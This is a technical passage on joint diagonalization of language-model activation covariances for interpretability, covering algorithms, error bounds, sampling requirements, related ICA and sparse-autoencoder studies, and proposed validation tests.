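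Whitening makes one matrix exactly diagonal, errors included, and the later rotations cannot correct those errors. In the earlier case, C₃ is the identity and no basis fits all three conditions. Whitening by C₃ gives the points (4, 2) and (1, 8) for conditions 1 and 2, and the best rotation is 37 degrees. The two readouts then have correlations of −0.64, 0.30 and 0 in the three conditions. Minimizing J₃ over all bases instead gives correlations of about 0.5, 0 and −0.4, and lowers J₃ from 0.61 to 0.44. Neither basis is correct, since the model is false, but they differ because whitening put all the misfit into conditions 1 and 2.

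### An algorithm without the perpendicular constraint

Ablin and colleagues minimize J₃ over all invertible matrices. Their algorithm uses whitening only as a starting point:

1. Set B to the matrix that whitens the average covariance.
2. Compute Dₖ = BCₖBᵀ for every condition.
3. For each pair of features a and b, compute two averages over the conditions: Gₐᵦ, the average of the off-diagonal entry (a, b) divided by the variance of a, and Γₐᵦ, the average of the variance of b divided by the variance of a. Compute Gᵦₐ and Γᵦₐ in the same way.
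4. Calculate the correction Sₐᵦ = (ΓᵦₐGₐᵦ − Gᵦₐ) / (ΓₐᵦΓᵦₐ − 1), and likewise Sᵦₐ.
5. Replace B with (I − αS)B. Start with α = 1 and halve it until J₃ decreases.
6. Return to step 2 until the corrections are negligible.

The full problem has d² unknowns that all interact. Near a solution, however, the matrices Dₖ are almost diagonal, so the unknowns for each pair of features barely interact with those for other pairs. Step 4 therefore solves a separate two-variable problem for each pair.

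Separation fails when the correction's denominator is zero, because the data then cannot determine the correction. Ablin and colleagues prove that this happens exactly when two variance profiles are proportional. For example, the proportional profiles (4, 8) and (1, 2) have Γ values of 1/4 and 4, and the denominator is zero. For the profiles (4, 1) and (1, 4), which are not proportional, both Γ values are 2.125 and the denominator is 3.5.

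The algorithm was about ten times faster than Pham's original method in tests on sets of 100 matrices of size 40 × 40, some synthetic and some from brain recordings. Both methods converged more slowly when the matrices had no exact joint diagonalizer, and activation covariance matrices will not have one.

### Memory and computing time

One 4,096 × 4,096 matrix in double precision takes 134 megabytes, so ten conditions need 1.3 gigabytes and 1,000 need 134 gigabytes. Computing BCₖBᵀ for one condition takes two matrix multiplications, or about 4d³ operations. Ablin and colleagues state that the number of operations in a pass is proportional to Kd², but de Vlaming and Slob count the multiplications and get Kd³. With ten conditions, a pass takes about 2.7 trillion operations, or about 0.3 seconds on a processor that performs 10 trillion per second. A hundred passes would take about half a minute,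 or a few minutes if step 5 often has to try several values of α.

A sweep of pairwise rotations needs a similar amount of arithmetic but divides it into 8.4 million small steps, which run inefficiently on a graphics processor unless it handles many separate pairs at once. Newton's method without the pairwise simplification is infeasible because its table of second derivatives would have 16.8 million rows and columns and take up more than two petabytes.

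Faster methods exist for larger problems. In de Vlaming and Slob's method, the amount of computation per pass does not grow with the number of conditions. The method requires perpendicular directions, so it would need whitened data. It also keeps only the leading d/K eigenvectors of each matrix, which is about 410 for ten conditions and 4,096 dimensions. They tested it on matrices with up to 500 dimensions.

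He and Kressner (2022), in *Randomized Joint Diagonalization of Symmetric Matrices*, avoid most of the iteration by applying a standard eigenvalue solver to random combinations of the matrices. *A randomized algorithm for simultaneously diagonalizing symmetric matrices by congruence* extends the idea to directions that are not perpendicular. Its method forms two random combinations and solves one generalized eigenvalue problem. If the matrices are within ε of an exactly diagonalizable set, the remaining error is, with high probability, at most proportional to ε. For practical use, the paper recommends combining the method with an optimization algorithm.

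These steps take little compute compared with obtaining the data. Adding one activation to a 4,096-dimensional covariance matrix takes about 34 million operations, while running an 8-billion-parameter model on one token takes about 16 billion.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran joint diagonalization on matrices from a transformer, though not on activation covariances. Their paper, *Why Muon Outperforms Adam*, compares two optimizers, the algorithms that update weights during training. The researchers approximated the curvature of the training loss for each attention matrix in a 9-million-parameter model, using four pairs of 256 × 256 factors, then ran 20 sweeps of pairwise rotations on the four factors from each side. In the resulting shared perpendicular basis, the diagonal entries accounted for an average of 89 percent of the sum of squared entries for one side and 85 percent for the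 other.

Such scores are hard to interpret without a control. Random directions in 256 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so four matrices that each have one dominant, randomly chosen direction would also score close to 100 percent. The curvatures in this study were highly concentrated, with values that fell by more than six orders of magnitude. Activation covariances often have a few dominant directions too, so an analyst should compare any such score with the score for matrices with the same eigenvalues but random eigenvectors.

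### The error formula for a pair of features

Computing a basis is therefore affordable, but errors in the covariance matrices may make it wrong. To see how they spread, suppose the estimated basis is close to the true one, so that B = (I + Δ)A⁻¹ for some small matrix Δ. The entry Δᵢⱼ is the amount of feature j that leaks into the readout of feature i. Let nₖ be the (i, j) entry of A⁻¹EₖA⁻ᵀ, the error matrix expressed in feature coordinates. Ignoring products of small quantities, the (i, j) entry of BCₖBᵀ is

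Δᵢⱼλₖⱼ + Δⱼᵢλₖᵢ + nₖ

where λₖᵢ and λₖⱼ are the variances of the two features in condition k. Minimizing the sum of the squares of these entries over the conditions is an ordinary regression with two explanatory variables, the two variance profiles. If the profiles are nearly proportional, a regression can hardly tell their contributions apart.

The solution for Δᵢⱼ uses only the part of profile λⱼ that is perpendicular to λᵢ. If ρᵢⱼ is the cosine between the profiles, that part has length ‖λⱼ‖√(1 − ρᵢⱼ²). With n as the list of the errors nₖ, this gives

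|Δᵢⱼ| ≤ ‖n‖ / (‖λⱼ‖ √(1 − ρᵢⱼ²))

The square-root factor increases the error more as the profiles become closer to proportional. At the example's cosine of 0.47, it adds only 13 percent, but it multiplies the error by 7 at a cosine of 0.99 and by 71 at 0.9999.

Afsari's bound contains the larger factor cond(A)²/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the modulus of uniqueness and cond(A) is the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value of A. The factor contains 1 − ρ² rather than its square root because the bound adds the sizes of two terms that nearly cancel when the profiles are similar. Kuleshov and colleagues restate the bound in this form and extend it to data with fewer features than dimensions. The bound is a safe upper limit, but in the regression the error grows only as 1/√(1 − ρ²).

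The factor cond(A)² comes from the change of coordinates. Multiplying by A⁻¹ on one side and A⁻ᵀ on the other can magnify an error by up to 1 divided by the square of A's smallest singular value. The true covariance matrix can be as large as the variances times the square of A's largest singular value. If an error is a fixed fraction of that matrix, these two factors multiply to give cond(A)². In the example, cond(A)² is 6.9. It would be between 100 and 10,000 if the writing directions were as close together as the Koopman modes that Dhor and Chen measured, which had condition numbers of 10 to 100.

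This magnification applies to errors that don't depend on A, such as rounding, but not to sampling error under the mixing model. The sample covariance of x = As is exactly A times the sample covariance of s times Aᵀ, so converting to feature coordinates cancels A. Features with almost parallel writing directions are then no harder to separate than features with perpendicular ones, provided the model holds and the analyst minimizes J₃ with enough numerical precision.

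### How different the conditions must be

With two conditions, each feature's profile is a direction in a plane, so the more features there are, the closer together some profiles must be. Afsari's general bound is ρ ≥ cos(π/(n − 1)) for n features. The bound exceeds 0.98 for 20 features. For 768 features, the width of GPT-2 small's activations, it is so close to 1 that 1/(1 − ρ²) is at least about 60,000.

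The bound is stricter for covariance matrices, cos(π/(2(n − 1))), because variances cannot be negative and all the profiles therefore lie within a quarter of a circle. For 768 features, 1/(1 − ρ²) is at least about 240,000, so the square-root factor in the error formula is at least about 490.

If all 768 coordinates truly had variance 1 and no correlation, sampling error with 100,000 independent tokens per condition would make a typical off-diagonal entry of the covariance matrix wrong by about 0.003. These errors add up across the matrix, so its estimated eigenvalues would range from about 0.83 to 1.18 instead of all being 1. A single feature's estimated variance would have a standard error of 0.45 percent. Even if the 768 profiles were spaced as evenly as possible, neighbouring features near the middle of the range would have variance ratios only 0.41 percent apart, so the sampling error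 would be about as large as the difference needed to distinguish them.

The pairwise quantities in the algorithm of Ablin and colleagues allow a more exact calculation. Suppose each of K conditions has N independent Gaussian activations. Take the logarithm of the ratio between the two features' variances in each condition, and let s be the standard deviation of these logarithms across conditions. If the profiles are similar and we scale the features to have similar variances, the standard error of the leakage Δᵢⱼ is approximately

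1 / (s√(NK))

For the evenly spaced neighbours above, s is 0.002 and the standard error is 1.1, so each readout would contain about as much of the neighbouring feature as of its own. Reducing the error to 0.1 would take about 12 million independent tokens per condition, and about 340 million for 4,096 features.

Adding conditions helps far more than adding tokens, because two features are hard to separate only if their variance ratio stays nearly the same in every condition. The following table assumes that each feature's variance changes independently in each condition, typically by a factor of two. It gives the expected result for the closest of the 294,528 pairs among 768 features, with 100,000 tokens per condition.

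| Conditions | Variation in the log ratio, s | Standard error of the leakage |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.000003 | far above 1 |
| 3 | 0.0015 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.011 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.006 |

With two conditions, the closest pair of features is, by chance, much closer than it would be if the features were evenly spaced. Most pairs are still easy to separate, with errors of about 0.003, so a modulus near 1 can be a reason to distrust a few features rather than the whole basis. With ten conditions, even the worst pair is well separated. Little of this improvement comes from the larger total sample, since dividing the 200,000 tokens of the two-condition case among ten conditions would still give an error of only about 0.013.

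The assumption of independent changes is optimistic, because similar kinds of text, such as Python and JavaScript, may together provide little more information than one condition. An analyst can check this by comparing the estimated log variances across conditions. If three patterns explain most of the changes in 50 conditions, many pairs will be about as hard to separate as they would be with four well-chosen conditions.

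If one condition's covariance matrix is just a multiple of another's, such as C₃ = 2C₁, including it has the same effect on J₃ as collecting more tokens from condition 1, so larger activations alone are not evidence of different features.

The overall scale of a covariance matrix can also distort the modulus. Multiplying C₂ by 100 changes the example's profiles from (4, 1) and (1, 4) to (4, 100) and (1, 400). The modulus rises from 0.47 to 0.999, although the features are as easy to separate as before. J₃ is unaffected, but J₁ would weight condition 2 almost exclusively. Anyone who uses J₁ or reports the modulus should first scale the covariance matrices to a common size.

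### Very large coordinates

The calculations so far assume Gaussian activations. In many language models, however, a few coordinates take values far larger than the rest, often at only a few token positions. If a coordinate has variance 1 on most tokens but takes a value of 1,000 on one token in 1,000, those rare tokens contribute 99.9 percent of its variance. A sample of 100,000 tokens contains only about 100 of them, and the variance estimate depends almost entirely on those 100.

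J₁ and J₂ are especially vulnerable to rare tokens with large activations because they square covariance entries, which are already products of activations. J₃ ignores scale, but these tokens can still create a misleading feature. For example, if the large values occur at the start of each text, the feature's variance profile will mostly reflect how long the texts in each condition are. Excluding those positions would remove the feature, and the analyst should report the exclusion.

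Large values also cause rounding errors. Shirodkar and Narayanan (2026), in *Algebraic Dead Directions in LayerNorm Transformers*, measured the smallest variances in transformer activations and found that single precision was often insufficient. The factor cond(A)² applies in full to such measurements, so a covariance matrix in single precision cannot resolve directions whose standard deviation is below roughly 1/3,000 of the largest. They recommend double precision for activations with very large values. For two models, they also had to run the network in single precision instead of its usual 16-bit format.

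### Directions with almost no variance

J₃ and whitening both require every direction to have some variance, because J₃ takes the logarithm of a determinant and whitening divides by standard deviations. Normalization layers such as LayerNorm can break this requirement. LayerNorm subtracts the average of each activation's coordinates, divides by their spread and multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale γ. The subtraction makes the coordinates add up to zero, so one direction has no variance. Shirodkar and Narayanan show that, after the scaling, this direction is the vector with entries 1/γ, which an analyst can compute from the weights. In nine LayerNorm models with random weights, this predicted direction matched the measured direction of least variance almost perfectly.

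RMSNorm, which Llama models use, does not subtract the average, so it does not guarantee a direction with exactly zero variance. Activations taken from the residual stream before normalization have no such guaranteed direction either. But Shirodkar and Narayanan found that training creates other directions with almost no variance in both types of model.

The direction with exactly zero variance is the same in every condition, so the analyst can remove it without losing any information. Directions with very little variance are harder to handle, because some of them may carry features. Acharya and colleagues found that concept vectors leaned towards low-variance directions.

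A common remedy is to add a small multiple of the identity, λI, to every covariance matrix. de Vlaming and Slob do this without harm because their B is orthogonal, so the identity stays diagonal. With a non-orthogonal basis, it biases the result. After adding I to C₁ and C₂ in the example, the correct readouts have correlations of −0.29 and −0.26, so the algorithm would move away from the right answer towards directions that are closer to perpendicular. λ should therefore be small compared with the variance of any feature the analyst hopes to find, and the fit should be repeated with several values of λ.

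### Dependence between tokens

The sampling calculations also assumed that tokens are independent, but neighbouring tokens share a topic, a style and often a sentence. If each of two features has a correlation of 0.95 between one token and the next, and that correlation shrinks by the same factor with each further token, then 100,000 consecutive tokens give roughly as much information about the features' covariance as 5,100 independent tokens.

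Errors are larger for features that stay constant throughout a document. If the 100,000 tokens come from 100 documents, the analyst has only 100 independent observations of a pair of such features, so all the standard errors for that pair grow by a factor of about 32. With ten conditions, the error for the closest pair would rise from 0.006 to about 0.19, which is large enough to make a name based on a feature's strongest examples unreliable.

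Many short excerpts from different documents are better than a few long texts. To measure the remaining error, an analyst can randomly split the documents in each condition in half, compute a basis from each half and match the features between the two bases. The split has to be by document, because halves made of alternate tokens from the same texts would share most of their sampling error and agree even when both were wrong.

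## What experiments with related methods have found

No published experiment appears to have jointly diagonalized the covariance matrices of a language model's activations and then checked whether the resulting directions are interpretable. Someone may have tried the two-condition version under another name, since it requires only generalized eigenvectors. The available evidence comes from methods that use part of the same procedure.

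Wang and colleagues ran joint diagonalization on matrices from a transformer, but those matrices described the curvature of the training loss. *A Joint Matrix Factorization Analysis of Multilingual Representations* (2023) used data more like the data conditions considered here. It took one matrix Rₗ per language, containing the covariances between the representations of a monolingual and a multilingual model, and factorized them all together:

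Rₗ = Uₗ Σₗ Vᵀ

The factorization uses the same V for every language, while Uₗ and the diagonal matrix of weights Σₗ differ by language. Joint diagonalization is stricter because it requires the same matrix on both sides of the diagonal matrix. The factorization was meant to compare languages, not to name individual directions.

### Independent components in three language models

The most detailed evidence about bases with no more directions than dimensions comes from ICA. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that early uses of ICA on activations gave no gain in interpretability over sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, argue that the standard software caused this result. They fitted ICA separately to each layer of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base, using one million residual-stream activations per layer from a public text collection.

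The method whitens the activations, then chooses the rotation that makes the coefficients as non-Gaussian as possible. It pools all the text, so it does not compare conditions.

The standard algorithm often failed to converge, and Liu and Han made two main changes. They divided each activation by its length before fitting, which reduces the influence of very large activations. They also accepted a layer if at least 95 percent of its components had settled. The table shows the results for GPT-2 Small's 12 layers.

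| Activations | Acceptance rule | Layers accepted | Total iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | All components settled | 2 | 3,492 |
| Raw | 95 percent settled | 6 | 2,954 |
| Divided by length | All components settled | 8 | 3,107 |
| Divided by length | 95 percent settled | 10 | 2,741 |

When a layer still failed, they halved the number of components and tried again.

An algorithm can converge on inaccurate components. With 1,000 activations per layer, nine layers met the stricter convergence rule, one more than with a million, even though 1,000 activations are far too few to estimate a full basis for GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions. Someone who fits a joint diagonalizer could also mistake convergence for a reliable result.

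Dividing each activation by its length could also help joint diagonalization. This divides all of a token's feature coefficients by the same number, so the writing directions stay the same. However, it also rescales the mean activation by a different amount for each token, and the resulting variation could show up as an extra feature.

### Labels for the components

To test interpretability, Liu and Han randomly sampled 50 settled components from each model. Expert annotators read the texts on which each component was strongest, proposed a label, and tested the label on new prompts. They labelled 142 of the 150 components, 127 of them with high confidence. Many of the labels were simple, since 54 components responded mainly to particular words and 33 to short phrases. Others tracked broader properties, such as Turkish text or discussion of immigration policy.

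A second expert then tested the 127 high-confidence labels with pairs of prompts, one that should activate the component and one that should not. They found full support for 121 labels and partial support for the other six. One GPT-2 component labelled "gaming language" scored 21.5 on video-game advice not to fight "before dragon" unless a teammate had a certain ability ready. It scored 0.2 on a sentence with the same structure about not leaving before dinner.

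These prompt tests are better evidence than a list of top examples, because a wrong label can fail them. But the annotators looked only at ICA components, so the audit does not show how many random directions or principal components would also have received labels. An audit of joint diagonalizers should mix in such directions without telling the annotators which are which.

The sign of an ICA component is arbitrary, and its positive and negative sides can respond to different things. The annotators therefore labelled each side separately. In the random audit, however, they labelled only the side with the strongest example, so the 142 labels cover only one side of each component.

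Liu and Han also measured how much preceding text a component needs. They shortened the text before a token to find the shortest excerpt that kept the component among the 15 strongest. Components with higher kurtosis tended to need less context, with rank correlations of −0.41 to −0.50 in the three models. Their top examples are easier to interpret because the relevant words are close together.

Joint diagonalization does not select for high kurtosis, so it might find more features that depend on long passages. These features would be harder to label, and because they change slowly within a document, their variances would be harder to estimate.

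### Comparison with sparse autoencoders

Liu and Han compared ICA components with public SAEs on SAEBench, a standard set of tests. Its sparse probing test trains a classifier on only the few features that best separate two classes of text. On this test, ICA performed about as well as the SAEs and consistently better than PCA across eight datasets and two layers per model.

The comparison with PCA is the most relevant to joint diagonalization. If PCA and ICA both keep every dimension, their outputs contain the same information and differ only in their axes. ICA's advantage therefore suggests that some axes concentrate information about a concept much better than PCA's. This comparison does not test whether differences between conditions would identify those axes.

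The second test removes the features most associated with one class and measures the effect on classifiers for that class and for others. ICA did better than the SAEs when the test removed a small or moderate number of features, but the SAEs matched and sometimes beat it when the test removed more. Liu and Han caution that this test is sensitive to its settings.

ICA and SAEs found partly different directions. For most ICA components, the closest SAE feature had a moderate cosine similarity. A GPT-2 component for the word "after" had a cosine similarity of 0.44 with its closest SAE feature. That feature was also the most active SAE feature on the component's strongest example. For a component labelled "water, removed", the closest SAE feature had a cosine similarity of 0.10 and was inactive on the component's strongest example.

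One ICA component stayed active across "bank", "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash" in a sentence, while SAE features more often peaked at a single token. If joint diagonalization gave similar components, they might describe the subject of a passage better than the role of each word.

### Features that depend on the random seed

An interpretable feature is less useful if refitting the method gives a different one. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same activations from layer 7 of GPT-2, changing only the random initialization. Each SAE had 16,384 features and used 64 of them per token. The researchers counted a feature as reappearing in another SAE if one of that SAE's writing directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the feature's own.

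About 52 percent of features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other SAEs. About 10 percent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 percent. The stable features mattered much more for reconstructing activations and predicting the next token, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features to allow for their lower frequency. Thirty-nine percent of automatic explanations of unstable features mentioned substrings, compared with 11 percent for stable features.

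These figures are also evidence about superposition. About 8,500 features (52% of 16,384) were stable, in a space of 768 dimensions. Some may be finer versions of the same broader feature, and the count may depend on the dictionary size the researchers chose. But if even a tenth of them are distinct, that is about 850 features, more than the 768 directions ordinary joint diagonalization can provide.

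Together, the unstable features occupied a similar subspace in every SAE, although the individual directions within it changed. That subspace had an effective dimension of about 450 to 500 out of 768. A random subspace of that size would contain about 60 percent of an arbitrary vector's squared length, so some overlap is expected by chance. The stronger evidence of a shared subspace is that one SAE's main directions described a second SAE's unstable features almost as well as the second SAE's own main directions did.

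Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect in 32-dimensional synthetic data. They placed 80 features in general positions and 20 in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 features almost perfectly, but a feature learned for the plane had only about a 25 percent chance of reappearing with another seed.

This resembles the free rotation that joint diagonalization leaves when variance profiles are proportional, but the cause is different. Joint diagonalization would have difficulty with the plane because it can return only two directions for 20 features. The angle between two writing directions is not in itself a problem for the method.

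Even after training on 10 billion tokens, about 8 percent of features were still unstable. On a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, but automatic explanations of the features could still score well, so measuring reproducibility showed a problem that the explanation scores did not.

Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, found much less agreement in the small model Pythia-70M. Fewer than 2 percent of features matched across three seeds under a stricter rule that compared both reading and writing directions. Even for writing directions alone, fewer than 10 percent had a match with a cosine above 0.7. How unstable features are depends on the model and the training procedure, so the GPT-2 figures are not typical of every SAE.

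Jedryszek and Crook found that adding a penalty on large weights raised the shared fraction to about 35 percent of the surviving features. But only 1,699 of 16,384 features survived in the version they used for steering, so the number of shared features rose only from at most about 330 to roughly 600. Among features with a valid explanation, steering succeeded in 13 percent of trials, up from 6.3 percent. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary.

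Neither study measures the main source of error in joint diagonalization, which is the choice of text. Gerasimov and colleagues gave every SAE the same activations in the same order, so their results show how much the solution can vary when the objective and data are fixed. A joint diagonalizer with a unique best solution could give the same answer from every starting point and still change with the text, so the comparable test is to fit it on separate sets of documents.

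### A dictionary shared across models

In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) looked for features shared across four language models with about one billion parameters each: Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3. They trained one set of features on all four, with a separate encoder and decoder for each model. The shared features explained 96.6 percent as much variance as SAEs trained for each model alone. Shared features' activations were 1.8 times as strongly correlated across models as those of features matched after separate training.

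Part of this agreement comes from the training objective, which rewards using one model's coefficients to reconstruct another model's activations. Joint diagonalization also imposes sharing, because it returns one basis for all the conditions even if they don't share one. In both cases, data that was not used to find the features gives better evidence of sharing.

Ognev and colleagues tested a shared dictionary on a held-out model. They trained it on three models, froze it, and fitted a new encoder and decoder for the fourth. On average, the result explained 97.9 percent as much variance as the fourth model's own SAE. This is encouraging, but the new encoder and decoder have millions of adjustable weights. A held-out condition is a harder test for joint diagonalization because B is already fixed.

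A shared feature did not always have the same role in each model. The average correlation between models was 0.52 for scores of how features relate to the input and 0.48 for scores of how they affect the output. Descriptions of what activates a feature transferred better than these scores did. Similarly, a feature could respond to the same topic in news and fiction but affect the model's predictions differently, and covariance matrices would not reveal the difference.

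### Directions shared across tasks

In DecodeShare, the pooled-PCA study described earlier, Shao and colleagues compared tasks such as arithmetic and common-sense questions. They counted a direction as shared if it accounted for at least 0.1 percent of the retained variance in every task. When they shuffled or scrambled the data within tasks, almost no directions qualified.

Researchers removed 32 shared directions in layer 10 of Llama-2-7B while the model generated its answers, and accuracy on multiple-choice decisions fell from 44.1 to 28.5 percent. Removing control directions with the same number of dimensions and a similar total size had little effect. Accuracy also fell when the researchers estimated the directions without one task and then removed them during that task, which is evidence that something shared across several tasks can matter in a new one.

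However, part of the damage may come from removing the mean activation, which covariance matrices do not measure. The researchers subtracted each task's mean before finding the directions, but during the intervention they removed the whole component of the activation along those directions, including its mean. Restoring the component from a different example repaired many answers, about as often as restoring the original one. Components from other steps of the same answer worked almost as well. This suggests that much of what the model lost was nearly constant. An experiment with joint diagonalization should therefore set a feature to its average value, so that it tests only the variation that the covariance matrices describe.

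The effect of removing directions also depended on the stage of processing at which they were estimated. In a comparison across seven tasks, removing 48 directions estimated during generation lowered accuracy by an average of 19.5 percentage points, while removing 48 estimated from the end of the prompt changed it by only 0.2 points. A basis fitted to prompts therefore may not describe generated text.

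The same data would suit joint diagonalization well, because the tasks already provide separate covariance matrices and the shared subspace is small enough to make estimation easy. A joint diagonalizer could replace the arbitrary PCA axes within that subspace, and the researchers could then test whether removing one of the new axes has a more specific effect than removing a PCA axis.

### A common basis for image domains

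Chen and Seghouane used joint diagonalization itself, but on image models and with perpendicular directions. They first tried their method on the iris dataset, which contains four measurements of each flower from three species. Their network reached the same value of the likelihood criterion as the standard algorithm.

The results also show that even the best common basis can fit poorly. For the first species, it leaves a covariance of 0.10 between two components with variances of 0.15 and 0.13. That is a correlation of about 0.7, hardly lower than between the original measurements. The algorithm converged correctly, but these species do not share a perpendicular basis. Reporting only convergence, or only an average over conditions, would hide the poor fit.

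The main experiments tested classifiers on visual styles absent from training. The covariance-based version of ResNet-50 averaged 69.5 percent accuracy across four benchmarks, compared with 68.7 percent for ordinary training. It was better on three benchmarks and worse on the fourth. It also added components that rescale the network's features, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the common basis.

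The experiment provides limited evidence about existing language models for two reasons. First, the training objective penalized correlations in the common basis, which encourages activations that fit the joint diagonalization model. Ordinary training has no such penalty. Second, each training step estimated covariances in 256 dimensions from 32 images per style. Each estimated matrix has rank at most 31, so it cannot determine a complete basis. The experiment shows that joint diagonalization can be part of a working network, but not that it finds features already present in one.

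### Separation methods on calcium recordings

In neuroscience, the steps that follow separation may distort later analyses. Calcium imaging records changes in brightness that reflect the activity of neurons. In *Blind Source Separation Can Distort Behavior and Connectivity Analyses of Calcium Transients*, Adedayo (2026) tested four methods for cleaning such recordings. Two of them, SOBI and JADE, use joint diagonalization, and the other two are forms of ICA. Each method splits a recording into components, discards those that look like artefacts and rebuilds the recording from the rest.

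Adedayo generated synthetic recordings with known connections between neurons, 240 for each separation method, and added artefacts. Adedayo then tried to recover the connections with three groups of algorithms. The F1 score combines the share of reported connections that are real with the share of real connections that are found, and a perfect score is 1.

| Recording | First group | Second group | Third group |
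|---|---|---|---|
| Without artefacts | 0.750 | 0.714 | 0.857 |
| With artefacts | 0.585 | 0.500 | 0.658 |
| After removal of components | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These are median scores. After cleaning, the algorithms usually found no connections. Cleaning also made the recordings less similar to the artefact-free ones, lowering the median correlation from 0.83 to 0.60.

The damage came from discarding components that also contained useful signals. Changing the basis was not the main problem, because recordings rebuilt from all the components often gave results similar to those from the uncleaned recordings. In a language model, removing a supposed feature could likewise remove parts of several others. A large change in the model's output would then show that the direction affects the output, but would not confirm its label.

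The study also included real recordings from four zebrafish larvae. When Adedayo fitted the separation to a whole recording and picked the best version afterwards, an index of how well the data predicted tail movements rose by 4 to 318 percent. In a stricter analysis of three fish, with everything fitted on training data only, separation still helped in some cases, but PCA and simple smoothing often did as well or better. An analyst who chooses conditions, layers or components after seeing the results could exaggerate the benefits of joint diagonalization in the same way.

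Cleaning made the estimated connection networks much denser in the real recordings but almost empty in the synthetic data, so the direction of the distortion was not predictable. These analyses depend on the timing of signals, so the numbers do not transfer to language models, but each later use still needs to be tested separately there.

### A decisive test

A test of joint diagonalization should begin with synthetic activations, because the analyst then knows the true features. The analyst could generate 768-dimensional activations for 11 conditions, fit the basis to ten of them and hold out the last. Each feature would have a random writing direction. All features would have the same typical variance, but each feature's variance would change independently between conditions, usually by about a factor of two. The analyst could make one dataset with 768 features and another with 8,000, roughly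 the number of stable features in the GPT-2 study.

With 100,000 independent tokens per condition, the typical correlation between two coordinates in the held-out condition should be roughly as follows.

| Planted features | Whitening and a random rotation | Joint diagonalizer |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 0.03 | 0.003 |
| 8,000 | 0.009 | 0.009 |

The value of 0.003 is sampling error. With 8,000 features, the correlations are small in any whitened basis because each coordinate averages over thousands of features whose variances change independently. Evidence for the mixing model therefore has to come from the gap between the joint diagonalizer and a random rotation, not from small correlations in a held-out condition alone. That gap is tenfold with 768 features and disappears with 8,000.

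The analyst should also plant cases in which the method ought to fail. If two features have proportional profiles, fits to different samples should recover the same plane but different directions within it. If two features have a correlation of 0.5, the recovered directions should tilt by the amount the earlier formula predicts. An evaluation that counts these cases as successes is too lenient to use on real activations.

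For a real model, the analyst needs at least three conditions, preferably ten or more, and should hold out each in turn. A held-out condition that resembles the average of the others is a weak test. In the earlier two-feature example, the variances in condition 3 are 2 and 3. After whitening by the average of conditions 1 and 2, the correlation in condition 3 is at most 0.2 under any rotation, so even the worst basis would look fairly good.

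For the main control, the analyst shuffles the documents' labels among the fitted conditions and recomputes the basis. The pooled data stay the same, so whitening gives nearly the same result, but the labels no longer correspond to how variances change. The analyst must then test both the original and shuffled bases on the real held-out condition. Testing the shuffled basis on a shuffled condition would be misleading, because all shuffled conditions have similar covariance matrices, which whitening alone makes almost diagonal.

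The analyst can measure reproducibility by fitting a basis to each half of the documents and matching the features by the correlation between their readouts on new text. Repeating the fit on one half from several starting points would separate the algorithm's instability from sampling error. In 768 dimensions, the best match for a random direction among 768 others has a cosine of about 0.12, so matches need to be far above that. The analyst should also test an untrained network, because it may give reproducible features too.

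ICA run within a single condition is an independent check on joint diagonalization because it cannot use changes in variance between conditions. If both methods return the same directions, a shared error is less likely. ICA run on data pooled across conditions would be a weaker check because it partly uses the same changes in variance.

A comparison of the joint diagonalizer with PCA, SAEs and neurons should allow each method the same number of features. For example, it could measure the accuracy of a classifier that uses at most five features, or the change in output after setting five features to their averages. SAEs and neurons offer many more candidates, so the analyst should select features on one set of texts and measure the results on another. To test the labels, annotators should label a mixture of directions from every method, including the shuffled-label basis, and then write prompts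 that could prove their labels wrong. If as many labels succeed for the shuffled basis as for the real one, the differences between conditions have not made the directions easier to interpret.

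## What sign, scale and order leave undetermined

A basis that passed all of those tests would still give each feature an arbitrary sign, scale and place in the list. If B is a joint diagonalizer, so is

B′ = ΠDB

Here D is any diagonal matrix with no zeros on its diagonal, and Π is any permutation matrix, which reorders the rows of B. D scales each reading direction, and a negative entry also flips it. Nordhausen and Oja (2011), in *Independent Subspace Analysis Using Three Scatter Matrices*, write the same ambiguity as three matrices, one each for sign, positive scale and order.

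The writing directions, coefficients and variances change to compensate:

A′ = AD⁻¹Πᵀ,  s′ = ΠDs,  Λₖ′ = ΠD²ΛₖΠᵀ

Multiplying A′ by s′ gives As again, so the activations are the same, and every Λₖ′ is still diagonal. In the two-feature example, suppose we flip feature 1, multiply feature 2's coefficient by 3 and swap the two. The result is

```
B′ = |  0  3 |     A′ = | 1/3  −1 |
     | −1  1 |          | 1/3   0 |
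```

The variances are now 9 and 4 in condition 1, and 36 and 1 in condition 2. The fit is still perfect.

Changes of sign, scale and order form a group, because two in a row make another such change and any of them can be undone. With n features there are n! possible orders and 2ⁿ patterns of signs, so two features allow eight combinations of order and sign. Each feature can also have any positive scale. Without a convention that fixes sign, scale and order, a statement about a feature has a definite meaning only if no change in the group affects whether it is true.

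### Sign

Flipping the sign of a feature's coefficient doesn't change its variance, and its covariances with the other features are zero, so they stay zero. No method that uses only covariances can determine the sign. Kurtosis can't determine it either, because s and −s have the same fourth power. Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent Component Analysis*, note that an ICA search has two equally good solutions for each component, one for each sign.

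They call this sign ambiguity insignificant in most applications. That is reasonable for sound, since a voice recording multiplied by −1 sounds the same, but less so for language features. Chen and colleagues allow only non-negative coefficients in their model of activations because the opposite of a feature's direction would often stand for a different or even contradictory concept. Among the GPT-2 components that Liu and Han labelled, the one for "after" scored about −22 on sentences containing that word and between −1.0 and 1.5 when "when" or "through" replaced it. Someone who looked only at high positive scores would have missed what this component detects.

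Signs also affect how features appear to combine. In the example, the first activation coordinate is the sum of the two coefficients. If we flip the sign of feature 2, that coordinate becomes their difference.

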